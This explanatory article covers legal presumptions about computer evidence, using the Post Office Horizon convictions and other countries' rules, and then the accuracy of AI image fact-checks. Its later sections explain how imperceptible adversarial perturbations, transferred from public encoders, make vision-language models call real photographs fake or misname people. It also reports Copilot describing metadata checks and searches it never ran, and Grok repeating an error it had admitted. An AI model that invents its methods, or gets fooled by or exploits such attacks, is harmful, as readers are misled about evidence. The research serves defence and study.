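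In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. It thought the section was burdensome and did not address the usual causes of error. It reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or result from data entry mistakes. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts then returned to an old common-law presumption that mechanical instruments, such as speedometers, are in working order.

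Under the presumption, a prosecutor who offers a computer's output doesn't have to prove anything about the computer unless the defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned. The prosecutor must then prove that it was working. The defendant therefore doesn't have to prove a fault, but she has to find some evidence of one before anyone is obliged to investigate.

### The Post Office prosecutions

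Most British post offices are run by self-employed subpostmasters. Around 2000, the Post Office put their accounts onto Horizon, a program supplied by Fujitsu. If Horizon calculated that a branch should hold £30,000 and the subpostmaster counted £25,000, the Post Office usually treated the £5,000 difference as money she owed. The Post Office also brought many criminal prosecutions without going through the public prosecutor.

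The Ministry of Justice acknowledges that courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters. Computer Weekly reports that a High Court case later proved that errors in Horizon had caused phantom losses. Parliament quashed many of the convictions with a single statute in 2024.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was one of the few defendants who challenged Horizon directly at trial. The prosecutor told the jury that she would have noticed a real computer problem. A Fujitsu engineer vouched for the system, while her own expert had only limited data and could do little more than suggest what might have gone wrong. The jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

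Shortly before Misra's trial, the same engineer had described a bug in an internal note, which the High Court quoted in its 2019 judgment. In dozens of branches, the bug could make a discrepancy disappear from the subpostmaster's accounts while it remained in the Post Office's. Horizon displayed no warning, so a subpostmaster who didn't check her final report carefully could miss it. Nobody has shown that this bug affected Misra's branch, but it contradicted what the prosecutor said about users noticing problems. The Post Office didn't tell her lawyers about the bug.

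Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. Many defendants pleaded guilty, so no judge had to decide in their cases whether Horizon's figures were admissible. The presumption probably did harm indirectly, by letting prosecutors build a case around a shortfall without first checking that the shortfall was real.

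In *Hamilton v. Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had effectively reversed the burden of proof by treating shortfalls shown by its Horizon accounting system as real losses and leaving defendants to prove otherwise, while withholding the material they needed to do so. Jo Hamilton, the subpostmaster for whom the case is named, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working.

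Section 69 would not necessarily have saved her. After *Shephard*, evidence from a Post Office employee who had seen nothing wrong with Horizon might have satisfied it. According to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*, the government has also acknowledged that changing the presumption would not protect against a party that misleads the court. But section 69 at least required somebody to say that the system had worked, and the defense could then have asked that person how they knew.

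### Why invisible faults are different

The presumption makes sense for machines that fail visibly. If a traffic light shows red and green together, drivers notice, and a defendant can call one of them as a witness. But a false shortfall in Horizon looked the same on the subpostmaster's screen as a real one caused by an employee taking money.

A low overall error rate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a program balances the accounts of 12,000 branches every month and invents a shortfall in 1 balance in 10,000. That is about 14 false shortfalls among 144,000 balances a year. If thieves cause another 14 shortfalls, half of those the program reports are false, even though it is right 99.99% of the time, and the shortfalls are what prosecutors see. These numbers are invented, but they show why a court needs to know how often this kind of result is wrong. The program's record on the thousands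 of branches that balanced correctly is little help in estimating that.

Baroness Chakrabarti, who led an attempt to restore section 69, argued in a February 2026 debate that defendants, alone or even as a group, can hardly detect hidden flaws in a corporation's software (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The same difficulty would arise if a VLM misread an altered photograph, since its wrong answer would look like any other answer.

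### What the UK government has decided since

The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from January to April 2025, asking whether the presumption was still suitable and which evidence any new rule should cover. The Ministry proposed to include evidence that software *generates*, expressly including AI and algorithms, and to leave out evidence that a device merely *captures or records*.

In the crash case, the new rule would cover the AI reading but not the photograph. That seems sensible, but the line between the two kinds of evidence is not always clear. The ministry listed breathalyser readouts as captured evidence, although a breathalyser calculates its result from a measurement. Modern phones also process a picture heavily before saving it.

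Chakrabarti's February amendment would have restored section 69 for all computer evidence. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, accepted that the presumption "can create an enormous obstacle for defendants". But according to Parallel Parliament, she feared that the amendment could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because computer evidence now includes text messages, medical records and printouts from the driver licensing agency. She saw a stronger case for a rule limited to convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence.

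A narrower amendment followed in March. According to the text reprinted by Parallel Parliament, a court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This largely resolves the worry about a standstill, because most text messages would have gone unchallenged. A defendant would have had to raise a reasonable challenge, but would not have needed evidence of a particular fault. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the government said it would deal with the problem through court rules.

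The rules drafted so far are modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the Lords who had taken part in the debates, according to its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). The draft is meant to promote compliance with conditions already in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Under section 129 of that act, if a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the party offering the output as evidence must prove that the information was accurate. The section expressly preserves the presumption that the device was properly set or calibrated. Enforcing the section more strictly would catch inaccurate inputs but not a bug like the ones in Horizon.

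The committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working correctly. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on October 5, did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft belongs. By September, the ministry had not published the outcome of its call for evidence. English courts still apply the presumption nearly two years after the government called for it to be re-examined.

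### Canada's test of the storage system

Canada adopted wording close to section 69 in the same year that England gave it up. Section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act puts the burden of proving an electronic document's authenticity on the party offering it. That party needs only evidence capable of supporting a finding that the document is what it purports to be, a low threshold much like that of US Rule 901(a). The International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* lists similar statutes in several provinces.

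The proponent must also satisfy the *best evidence rule*, which traditionally required the original of a document. A computer file has no original in the usual sense, so section 31.2 lets the proponent prove the integrity of the system that recorded or stored the file. Under section 31.3, unless there is evidence to the contrary, a court accepts that integrity in any of these situations:

- There is evidence capable of supporting a finding that the system was operating properly at all material times, or that any malfunction did not affect the document's integrity, and there are no other reasonable grounds for doubt.
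- The opponent's side recorded or stored the document.
- Someone who is not a party recorded or stored it in the ordinary course of business, and not under the proponent's control.

The last two presumptions depend on who had a chance to tamper with the record. If the trucking company's own server holds an email admitting fault, the company has little ground to object when the car's driver offers it as evidence. A business that privately prosecutes someone using its own records, as the Post Office did, cannot use either presumption, because it is a party. But if it gives the same records to a public prosecutor, it is no longer a party, and the prosecutor may be able to use the third presumption even though the software has the same faults.

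The integrity test covers only how a system records and stores a document, so an accurate log of a chatbot's answer about the crash photograph would pass even if the answer was wrong.

Judges can still question the contents of electronic evidence. In *R. v. Aslami* (2021), Ontario's Court of Appeal overturned the convictions in a firebombing case that relied heavily on messages supposedly from the defendant. The court warned that there are many ways to make electronic evidence look like something it isn't, and told trial judges to examine its reliability rigorously.

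On October 20, 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, published guidance on evaluating digital media evidence. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the guidance has checklists for "acknowledged", "unacknowledged" and "indirect" AI evidence. The first two categories match the US Advisory Committee's distinction between evidence openly presented as AI output and suspected deepfakes. Maura Grossman makes the same distinction in Canadian Lawyer's *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*.

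The guidance helps judges ask the right questions, but it doesn't change the statute. As of June 2026, Canada had no single set of rules for AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Canada* (2026).

### Who has to raise the doubt, and with what information?

In India, a party offering a copy or printout of an electronic record must provide a certificate under Section 63 of the 2023 evidence act, as it had to under the provision that section replaced. The person in charge of the device and an expert sign the certificate, and the official form has a space for the file's hash value. In *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v. Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal* (2020), the Indian Supreme Court held that the certificate is mandatory unless the party produces the original device. The court made an exception for people who had done everything they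 could to get a certificate from an official who refused to give one.

German courts treat speed cameras more like English courts do. Once the national measurement institute has approved a type of camera and the police have used it correctly, a judge can rely on the reading unless there are concrete signs of an error. But in 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a driver's right to a fair trial includes access to relevant measurement data that the authorities hold outside the case file. The driver can therefore have an expert check the data for errors before having to identify one.

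| Legal system | Who has to act first? | What does that party need? |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, until 2000 | Proponent | Evidence that the computer was working properly, or that any fault made no difference |
| England and Wales, since 2000 | Opponent | Evidence that the computer may have been faulty |
| Canada | Proponent | Evidence that the storage system was sound, or facts that trigger a presumption |
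| India | Proponent | A signed certificate, or the original device |
| Germany, approved speed cameras | Opponent | Concrete signs of an error, with access to the data needed to find them |

The German example suggests that a presumption is much less dangerous if the opponent can inspect the machine's data. English prosecutors also have to disclose material that might undermine their case, but in the Horizon cases the Post Office both brought the prosecutions and owned the records. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked the government in March 2026 how a person could contest a computer error without proper access to the system.

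Sometimes little information about a computer system is left to disclose. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. When Lord Beamish first raised its faults, the Post Office said it had no information about the system, and campaigners had to piece the details together. In a speech that Parallel Parliament reprints, he told the Lords that by March 2026 the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal and the Post Office was opposing the appeal, although the woman convicted had already died.

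## Who relies on AI fact-checks of images, and how accurate are they on unaltered images?

Social media users request millions of AI fact-checks, while journalists and investigators use the same models more cautiously. Accuracy depends on the question and the model. Some recent models almost never mistake a real photograph for a fake, but one misclassified about two-thirds of real portraits as AI-generated. Chatbots have also been poor at identifying where news photographs came from.

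### Who asks, and about what

On X, anyone can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and get a public answer, usually in about a minute. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and another bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. That was 7.6% of everything people asked the two bots.

Most of these requests seem to be about claims rather than pictures. Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026) sampled 10% of verification requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Only 5% of the answered requests concerned the authenticity of an image or video, or roughly 15,000 requests over the two months. The true number must be higher, because the search terms included phrases such as "is this true" but not "is this real", the obvious question about a picture.

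People also ask Grok what a picture shows. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) used an AI model to sort 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 by purpose. Verification made up 17.8%, and requests for information, such as "Who is in this picture?", made up 36.6%. Outsiders can't make similar counts for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, because those conversations are private.

Professionals tend to treat chatbots' answers as leads. In CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, Foeke Postma, an investigator at the research group Bellingcat, says he uses chatbots to interpret details he might otherwise miss. AI systems also help with moderation by writing some of X's Community Notes, which are otherwise written by users and appear as corrections under posts. AI-written notes made up 11% of the notes rated helpful in December 2025 and about 18% in early January, according to Indicator's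 *Grok is this true*.

### Four different tasks

A person who asks "Is this real?" may want to know whether AI made the picture or whether it shows what the caption claims. Answering these two questions requires different information.

| Task | Typical question | What the answer depends on | Are the pixels enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing content | What does this show? | Visible objects and text | Usually |
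| Identifying a person or place | Who is this? Where is it? | Visible features, and knowledge of what people and places look like | Sometimes |
| Finding the original source | Who took it, and when? | A published copy, or the photographer's file and records | Almost never |
| Judging whether it is synthetic or edited | Did AI make or change this? | Traces left by the software, and the file's history | Only if the traces are detectable |

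A model could use the pixels alone to describe the truck and the stop line in the bystander's crash photograph. It might recognize the intersection from a street sign. But if she never posted the picture, no internet search will find its source.

### Describing what is there

AI models make mistakes fairly often even when they only describe an image. *HalluWord* (2026) tested six openly available models on 750 questions about real images. About 56% of the answers contained at least one hallucination, or invented detail, and 9.4% of all the words were hallucinated. The first figure is higher because an answer counts even if it is mostly right and includes only one invented detail, such as a traffic light that isn't in the picture. The test did not include the largest commercial models, which may well do better.

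### Naming people and places

Identifying where a photo was taken is one of the things these models do best. In *GeoAgent* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash named the right city 50.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the human reference group. The worst model was right about 14% of the time.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground*, measured how often models placed a photograph within a given distance of the true location, using three sets of photographs. These are the results for 25 kilometers:

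| Model | PAVED (2,524 street scenes) | MAPBench-V2 | IM2GPS3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39.4% | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.5% | 53.5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 54.7% | 45.1% | 51.2% |

A 25-kilometer radius can cover a whole city, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model could identify a single intersection. The best score among the three models within 500 meters was 19.2%.

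The errors are also uneven, which an average alone doesn't show. In *Not Where You Think* (2026), a location-finding method built on Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 9 kilometers and a mean error of 521 kilometers, because its guesses were usually close but occasionally on the wrong continent, or nearly so.

Models recognize famous faces, but their identifications can be out of date. Most of the chatbots CJR's researchers tested recognized the Vatican in a photograph of Pope Leo XIV but mistook him for one of his predecessors, and therefore got the date wrong too. CJR suggests this happened because the models were trained on far more pictures of the earlier popes.

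### Finding where a picture came from

The same test, run by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University in 2025, is the clearest measurement of how well chatbots identify a photograph's source. Researchers gave seven chatbots ten real photographs by photojournalists and asked for the location, date and photographer of each. Only 14 of 280 answers (5%) got all three right. GPT-5, the newest model tested, got all three right in just over a quarter of its answers.

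A reverse image search would have found most of this quickly. It converts the picture into a kind of fingerprint and looks for copies of the picture. The chatbots mostly wrote a description of the picture and searched for those words, which could fit many pictures. One chatbot confused a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco with a kitchen shelled in Ukraine, because both photographs showed a partly collapsed ceiling. Grok mistook a flood in Valencia for one in Venice because a man in the picture wore a "Venice Beach" shirt.

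GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a real image search, which probably explains its better score. Newer models may do this more consistently, so the 5% figure should not be applied to them without a new test.

On July 26, 2025, Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press (AP) photographed a girl begging for food in Gaza City. When X users asked about the picture, Grok wrongly identified her as a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq on August 10, 2014. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced the photograph to the AP with a reverse image search. Grok may have confused it with a 2014 Reuters photograph of a Yazidi girl, since AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* notes a vague resemblance between the two.

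Grok also wrongly said that photographs Senator Bernie Sanders had posted of a malnourished two-year-old in Gaza were from Yemen in 2016. Users filled the replies to Sanders with Grok's answer. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies typically reach small audiences, but people can evidently spread an answer much further by repeating it.

A third case shows that correcting a chatbot may not help. An Agence France-Presse (AFP) photographer photographed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in Gaza City on August 2, and Grok identified her as a Yemeni girl photographed in 2018. According to *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025), Grok eventually admitted the error but repeated it the next day. A French lawmaker who had posted the picture was accused of spreading disinformation. The French chatbot Le Chat also placed the girl in Yemen, even though its developer trains it partly on AFP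 articles.

Grok gave the wrong origin for these unaltered pictures, though it did not call them AI-generated. Many users took its answer as proof that the pictures were not genuine evidence of hunger in Gaza.

More recent models still make such mistakes. In February 2026, the British fact-checking organization Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims it was checking. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, many of them about images. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact published its article. Full Fact doesn't say how many answers were right, so an error rate can't be calculated from this count. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to posts instead of the image files.

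### Telling real photographs from generated ones

An AI model checking an image can call a real photograph fake or accept a fake as real. Two studies from 2026 measured both errors and got very different results.

In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models four labeled examples each, then tested them on 66 real portraits and 132 AI versions of them. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) used pictures closer to what a court would see, including damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs, had six image generators imitate each one, and tested four models on the results without giving them any examples.

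| Who judged | Test | Real photographs called fake | Fakes passed as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | Portraits | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| claude-fable-5 | Portraits | 22.7% | 0% |
| claude-opus-4.8 | Portraits | 68.2% | 3.8% |
| llama-4-maverick | Portraits | 1.5% | 81.8% |
| Adults aged 20 to 69 | Portraits | 14.3% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Evidence pictures | 0% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Evidence pictures | 0% | 46.2% |
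| Adults without forensic training | Evidence pictures | 35.8% | 34.6% |

In the evidence test, the four models made a total of 800 decisions about real photographs and never called one fake, largely because they called most images real. They caught an average of only 5.9% of the fakes made by the best generator, Gemini 3 Pro Image. A verdict of "genuine" from such a model is therefore weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

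Asking several models doesn't help much. In the evidence test, all four missed the same fake 38.8% of the time. Tan and colleagues calculate that this would have happened about 9.9% of the time if the models' mistakes had been independent.

Accuracy also depends on picture quality and on which generator made the image. In *REALIS* (2026), models without special training ranked a generated image as more suspicious than a real one 73% of the time when the images were clean and 59% when they were distorted. Guessing would give 50%. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), GPT-5.2, the best of six models, judged AI-made faces with 78.8% accuracy, but the six averaged 50.4% on faces made with Gemini 3.

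All of these tests compare real photographs with AI-generated pictures. They don't measure how often a model notices edits to part of a real photograph, although editing is the more likely accusation in a dispute over a crash. Full Fact recorded one case in which Grok called an edited picture of the politician Andy Burnham genuine.

The answers are also unstable. When Kim and colleagues repeated their test with different labeled examples, models on average changed their verdict at least once on about a quarter of the portraits. Some of these changes were random variation between runs. The Tow Center's researchers sometimes got "AI-generated" for a downloaded photograph and "real" for a screenshot of it.

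### Do people believe the answers?

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew that an answer came from Grok, their reactions differed by political party.

AI fact-checks are useful only if they are right. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an experiment in which a model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but its fact-checks did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model had wrongly called them false, and they believed false headlines more when the model was unsure about them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in *Large language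 models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) that a chatbot without its usual restrictions could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as effectively as it could lower it.

These experiments used written claims. People may be even less inclined to doubt an answer about a picture because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they assume the model sees what they see.

None of the experiments compared confident and hesitant wordings of the same verdict, so it isn't clear how much confident wording alone persuades people. The result for unsure answers suggests hedging can mislead people too.

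Confident wording is a poor guide to accuracy. In the evidence test, GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it chose 7. The newest models in the portrait test did better, and gpt-5.6-sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. But the reasons the 19 models gave almost never expressed doubt. When models judged a portrait to be AI-generated, they often cited skin that looked too smooth, whether or not the portrait was real.

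A chatbot can mislead readers more by inventing a method than by sounding confident. When Microsoft's Copilot was asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, its answer described reading the file's metadata, running three reverse image searches and checking copyright records, although the file had no metadata. The answer credited the picture to John Smith and placed it at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Readers usually can't check the basis of Grok's answers either, since Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of those answers named a source or gave a link.

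### Can anyone state an error rate?

An expert could honestly state an error rate for a narrow set of cases. For example, GPT-5.1 called none of 200 real evidence photographs fake when Tan and colleagues gave it their standard instructions. Because 200 is a small sample, the true rate could still be nearly 2%. The expert could not apply that figure to portraits, edited photographs or judgments about where a picture was taken.

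She could not extend it to another test of the same model either. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 87.1% on the portraits and 66.2% on the evidence pictures, with real and fake images weighted equally in both scores. Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.0 Flash placed 51.2% of the IM2GPS3K photographs within 25 kilometers of where they were taken, but *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reported only 20.7%. In the second test, the model placed only 29.2% within 2,000 kilometers, so it may often have given no usable location.

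A product's name doesn't identify which model someone used. Full Fact couldn't tell which versions people get in the companies' apps. Google replied that its website consistently debunked the same claims and that Full Fact had tested outdated models. Renault and colleagues found that the Grok bot on X agreed with human fact-checkers less often than the versions of Grok they accessed directly.

As with Horizon's false shortfalls, the chance that a particular verdict is wrong depends on both the error rate and the share of submitted pictures that are fake. Suppose a court sees 1,000 disputed pictures, of which 50 are AI-generated, and claude-fable-5 performs as it did on the portraits. It would catch all 50 fakes but also flag about 216 of the 950 real photographs, so only 19% of its "fake" verdicts would be correct. If half the pictures were AI-generated, 81% of its "fake" verdicts would be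 correct.

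## How can a barely visible change make an AI misreport an image, and how often does it work?

Error rates like these apply only to pictures that nobody altered to fool a model. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six leading commercial models on adversarially perturbed pictures. The models described the scene the attacker had chosen about 48% of the time when no pixel value changed by more than 8 levels, and about 81% of the time when the limit was 16. Few researchers have tested models' verdicts on whether a picture is genuine, and their results vary much more.

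### From pixels to an embedding

A VLM usually processes an image in two steps, as described in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). An *image encoder* first converts the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. The language part of the model then writes its answer from those numbers rather than directly from the pixels. If the embedding of the crash photograph resembled that of a street market, the model would describe a street market.

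Many VLMs use CLIP or a similar encoder. CLIP's developers trained it on captioned pictures, so it can compare pictures with text. A photograph of a dog gets an embedding close to that of the words "a photograph of a dog". An attacker can therefore alter a picture so that its embedding is close to that of a phrase, such as "fake news", or of another picture.

The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common:

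$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots}{\text{length of } a \times \text{length of } b}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the crash photograph's embedding is (4, 3) and the phrase "fake news" has the embedding (0, 5). Both have length 5, so the similarity is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / 25, or 0.6. If someone alters the pixels so that the photograph's embedding becomes (3, 4), the similarity rises to 20 / 25, or 0.8.

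### The objective and the limit

An attacker wants the altered picture to have an embedding as close as possible to the target's, without changing any pixel value by more than a fixed amount. Zhang and colleagues write this as a standard optimization problem:

$$\text{maximize } \sum_{f} \text{similarity}\big(f(x), f(\text{target})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

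Here *s* is the original picture, *x* is the altered one, and *i* indexes the pixel values. Each *f* is a public image encoder, and the attacker sums over several of them to try to fool them all at once. The limit ε is called the *perturbation budget*.

Researchers write the budget as a fraction of 255, the highest pixel value. A budget of 8/255 allows the same change as in the hash example, where a value of 120 could move only between 112 and 128. A budget of 16/255 lets it move between 104 and 136.

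Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. According to an early explanation that Vice and colleagues mention, neural networks respond to small changes roughly as a weighted sum would. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in these tests, has 150,528 color values. Suppose a score is the sum of all these values, each multiplied by either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who knows the signs can raise the score by about 1,204 by moving every value 8 levels in the right direction. Moving each value 8 levels in a random direction typically changes the score by about 3, because most of the effects cancel out. The two pictures could look equally noisy to a person, although the attacker's change affects the score almost 400 times as much.

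A real encoder is far more complicated than a weighted sum, but if the encoder is public, anyone can still compute how each pixel value affects the embedding.

### Why the effect carries over to closed models

An attacker who has a complete copy of a model can control its output very precisely. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues altered pictures so that four openly available vision-language models, when asked for a description, produced exact sentences that the researchers had chosen and that had nothing to do with the picture. This worked about 90% of the time.

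Outsiders can't compute how each pixel affects the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Attackers instead alter the picture to fool public encoders and then submit it to the closed model, which often makes the same mistake. Researchers call this *transfer*. Zhang and colleagues chose a basic technique proposed in 2016 because they wanted to find out how much an unsophisticated attacker could do.

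Transfer seems to work because different models represent the content of pictures in similar ways. Nie and colleagues compared public CLIP encoders with those in two VLMs and found that their later stages, which represent what a picture is about, arrange the same 1,000 pictures in similar patterns.

Zhang and colleagues started with random noise and optimized it to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". A figure resembling Musk with a cigarette appeared in the noise, along with fragments of the words. When they gave this picture to Grok and asked for a new image based on it, Grok produced a realistic picture of Musk smoking. The alteration therefore contained something like a faint picture of the target, which other encoders could also detect.

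Transfer attacks are less reliable than attacks on a model the attacker has full access to. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that direct transfer worked less well against commercial models than against open ones, and attributed this to larger differences between the commercial models and the public encoders.

Even a perfect attack of this kind would have limits, because it changes only which picture the model responds to. Zhang and colleagues point out that no picture could make a model with access to current news answer "who died today?" with "Elon Musk". The model would search for other reports and find none.

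### Eight historical photographs

The most direct evidence on false verdicts of "fake" comes from Zhang and colleagues' May 2026 study. They altered eight photographs within a budget of 8/255 so that each would match the phrase "fake news". Besides the moon landing and the Japanese surrender, the photographs showed:

- the September 11 attacks
- the atomic bombings of Japan
- the selection of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz-Birkenau
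- the assassination of John F. Kennedy
- the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024
- the state funeral of Shinzo Abe

The researchers asked six models about the authenticity of each picture five times, which makes 40 answers per model.

| Model | Answers calling the event fake | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27 of 40 | 67.5% |
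| Llama 4 Maverick | 27 of 40 | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |

The paper's table shows that Qwen was fooled slightly less than half the time, which contradicts the paper's claim that every model except Claude Opus 4.6 was fooled in most cases. For seven of the eight photographs, every model called the event fake at least once in five tries.

These percentages are less precise than they look because the 40 answers cover only eight pictures. One model's five answers about the same picture tend to agree, so they are much weaker evidence than answers about five different pictures.

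Zhang and colleagues also chose the pictures and targets by hand. They say they didn't cherry-pick their examples, and they report the results for all eight photographs. But eight photographs selected as suitable for an attack can't show how often it would work on an ordinary picture of a crash.

Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether each answer called the event fake. That is easy to judge when the answer is a flat yes or no, but GPT-4o-mini could have classified an answer that only expressed doubt either way.

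The study's biggest gap is that it gives no results for the same eight photographs without alterations. The models would probably have called very few of them fake, because the pictures are so famous. But some models call unaltered real photographs fake. In the test by Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 did this with about two-thirds of real portraits. Without results for the unaltered photographs, nobody can say exactly how many of Claude Opus 4.6's 15 wrong answers the alterations caused.

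A comparison with pictures altered to match an unrelated phrase would have been useful too. The alterations leave faint noise, which might lead a model to call a photograph fake whatever phrase the researchers had chosen. ChatGPT's answer that the moon-landing picture "appears altered / synthetic" could be due to either the chosen phrase or the noise. If noise alone can produce such answers, a model might also call a grainy or badly compressed photograph fake when nobody has tampered with it.

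Other parts of the study show that the choice of target matters. Noise can't explain why models mistook an acne drug for a prenatal supplement. Some other experiments also included unaltered pictures. When the researchers showed the models a $440 watch and a $50 watch, every model recommended the $440 one, but all of them switched to the $50 watch after its picture was altered to match a Rolex.

### A weaker attack on the same kind of verdict

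Vice and colleagues also tested verdicts on whether pictures are real, and they did compare altered pictures with unaltered ones. Their main tests used a small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which rated each picture's realism from 0 to 10. The attack tried 20 random changes to the picture's finest detail, kept the one that moved the rating furthest in the desired direction, and repeated this up to five times. It didn't use an encoder to work out which changes would help.

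| Pictures | Called real before the attack | Called real after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Photographs of objects and animals (ImageNet) | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Tiny photographs (CIFAR-10) | 89.0% | 71.5% |
| Generated outdoor scenes | 95.9% | 99.2% |
| Generated fantasy scenes | 14.5% | 20.5% |

The attack lowered the average ratings of real pictures, but it rarely changed the verdicts except on the photographs that were only 32 pixels wide. The model also performed poorly without the attack, since it classified almost all the unaltered generated outdoor scenes as real.

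This is consistent with the results for the historical photographs. Random changes mostly cancel out, and choosing the best of 20 gains an attacker much less than computing the right change for every pixel. Together, the two studies suggest that someone who only adds noise to the crash photograph will probably not get a false verdict, while someone who uses a public encoder to compute the changes might.

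### Ninety false identities

Zhang and colleagues' test of identities gives clearer results than their test of historical photographs. They altered photographs of ten celebrities nine times each, once to match each of the other nine people, and asked four models who was in each of the 90 pictures. They left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, which refuse to identify people in photographs.

| Model | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the real person |
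|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |

The study again gives no results for the unaltered photographs, so the last column may count a model as fooled when it couldn't recognize the person in the original picture either. The middle column is hardly affected, because a model that failed to recognize Taylor Swift would very rarely happen to answer "Jackie Chan".

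The attacks worked better when both people in the pair were of the same gender, and worked only 23% of the time when the researchers tried to make a man pass as a woman. With ten celebrities, the groups are too small for firm conclusions, and pose or camera angle may explain some of the difference.

An attacker can try several pictures privately and use only one that works, so Zhang and colleagues consider their success rates a lower bound. At the 22.2% rate for Gemini, an attacker who prepares ten different pictures has about a 92% chance that at least one works, if each succeeds independently. Some people may be hard to disguise in any photograph, so failures are probably not independent and the real figure could be lower.

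A model's refusal to identify people didn't always protect it either. The researchers altered a screenshot of a New York Times article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki to match a photograph of Elon Musk. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified the person as Musk every time, although the article named Ahn. Only Llama 4 Maverick consistently identified him correctly.

The alterations also misled search engines. Google's reverse image search identified Donald Trump in an original photograph, but returned results about Musk for a copy altered to match him. Google, Yandex and Bing all returned generic results for an altered picture of the serial killer Ted Bundy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that letting a model search the web is unlikely to prevent false identifications. They report only individual searches, with no success rate, but these examples suggest that a slightly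 altered copy of a news photograph might not lead a fact-checker to its source.

### What gives the attack away

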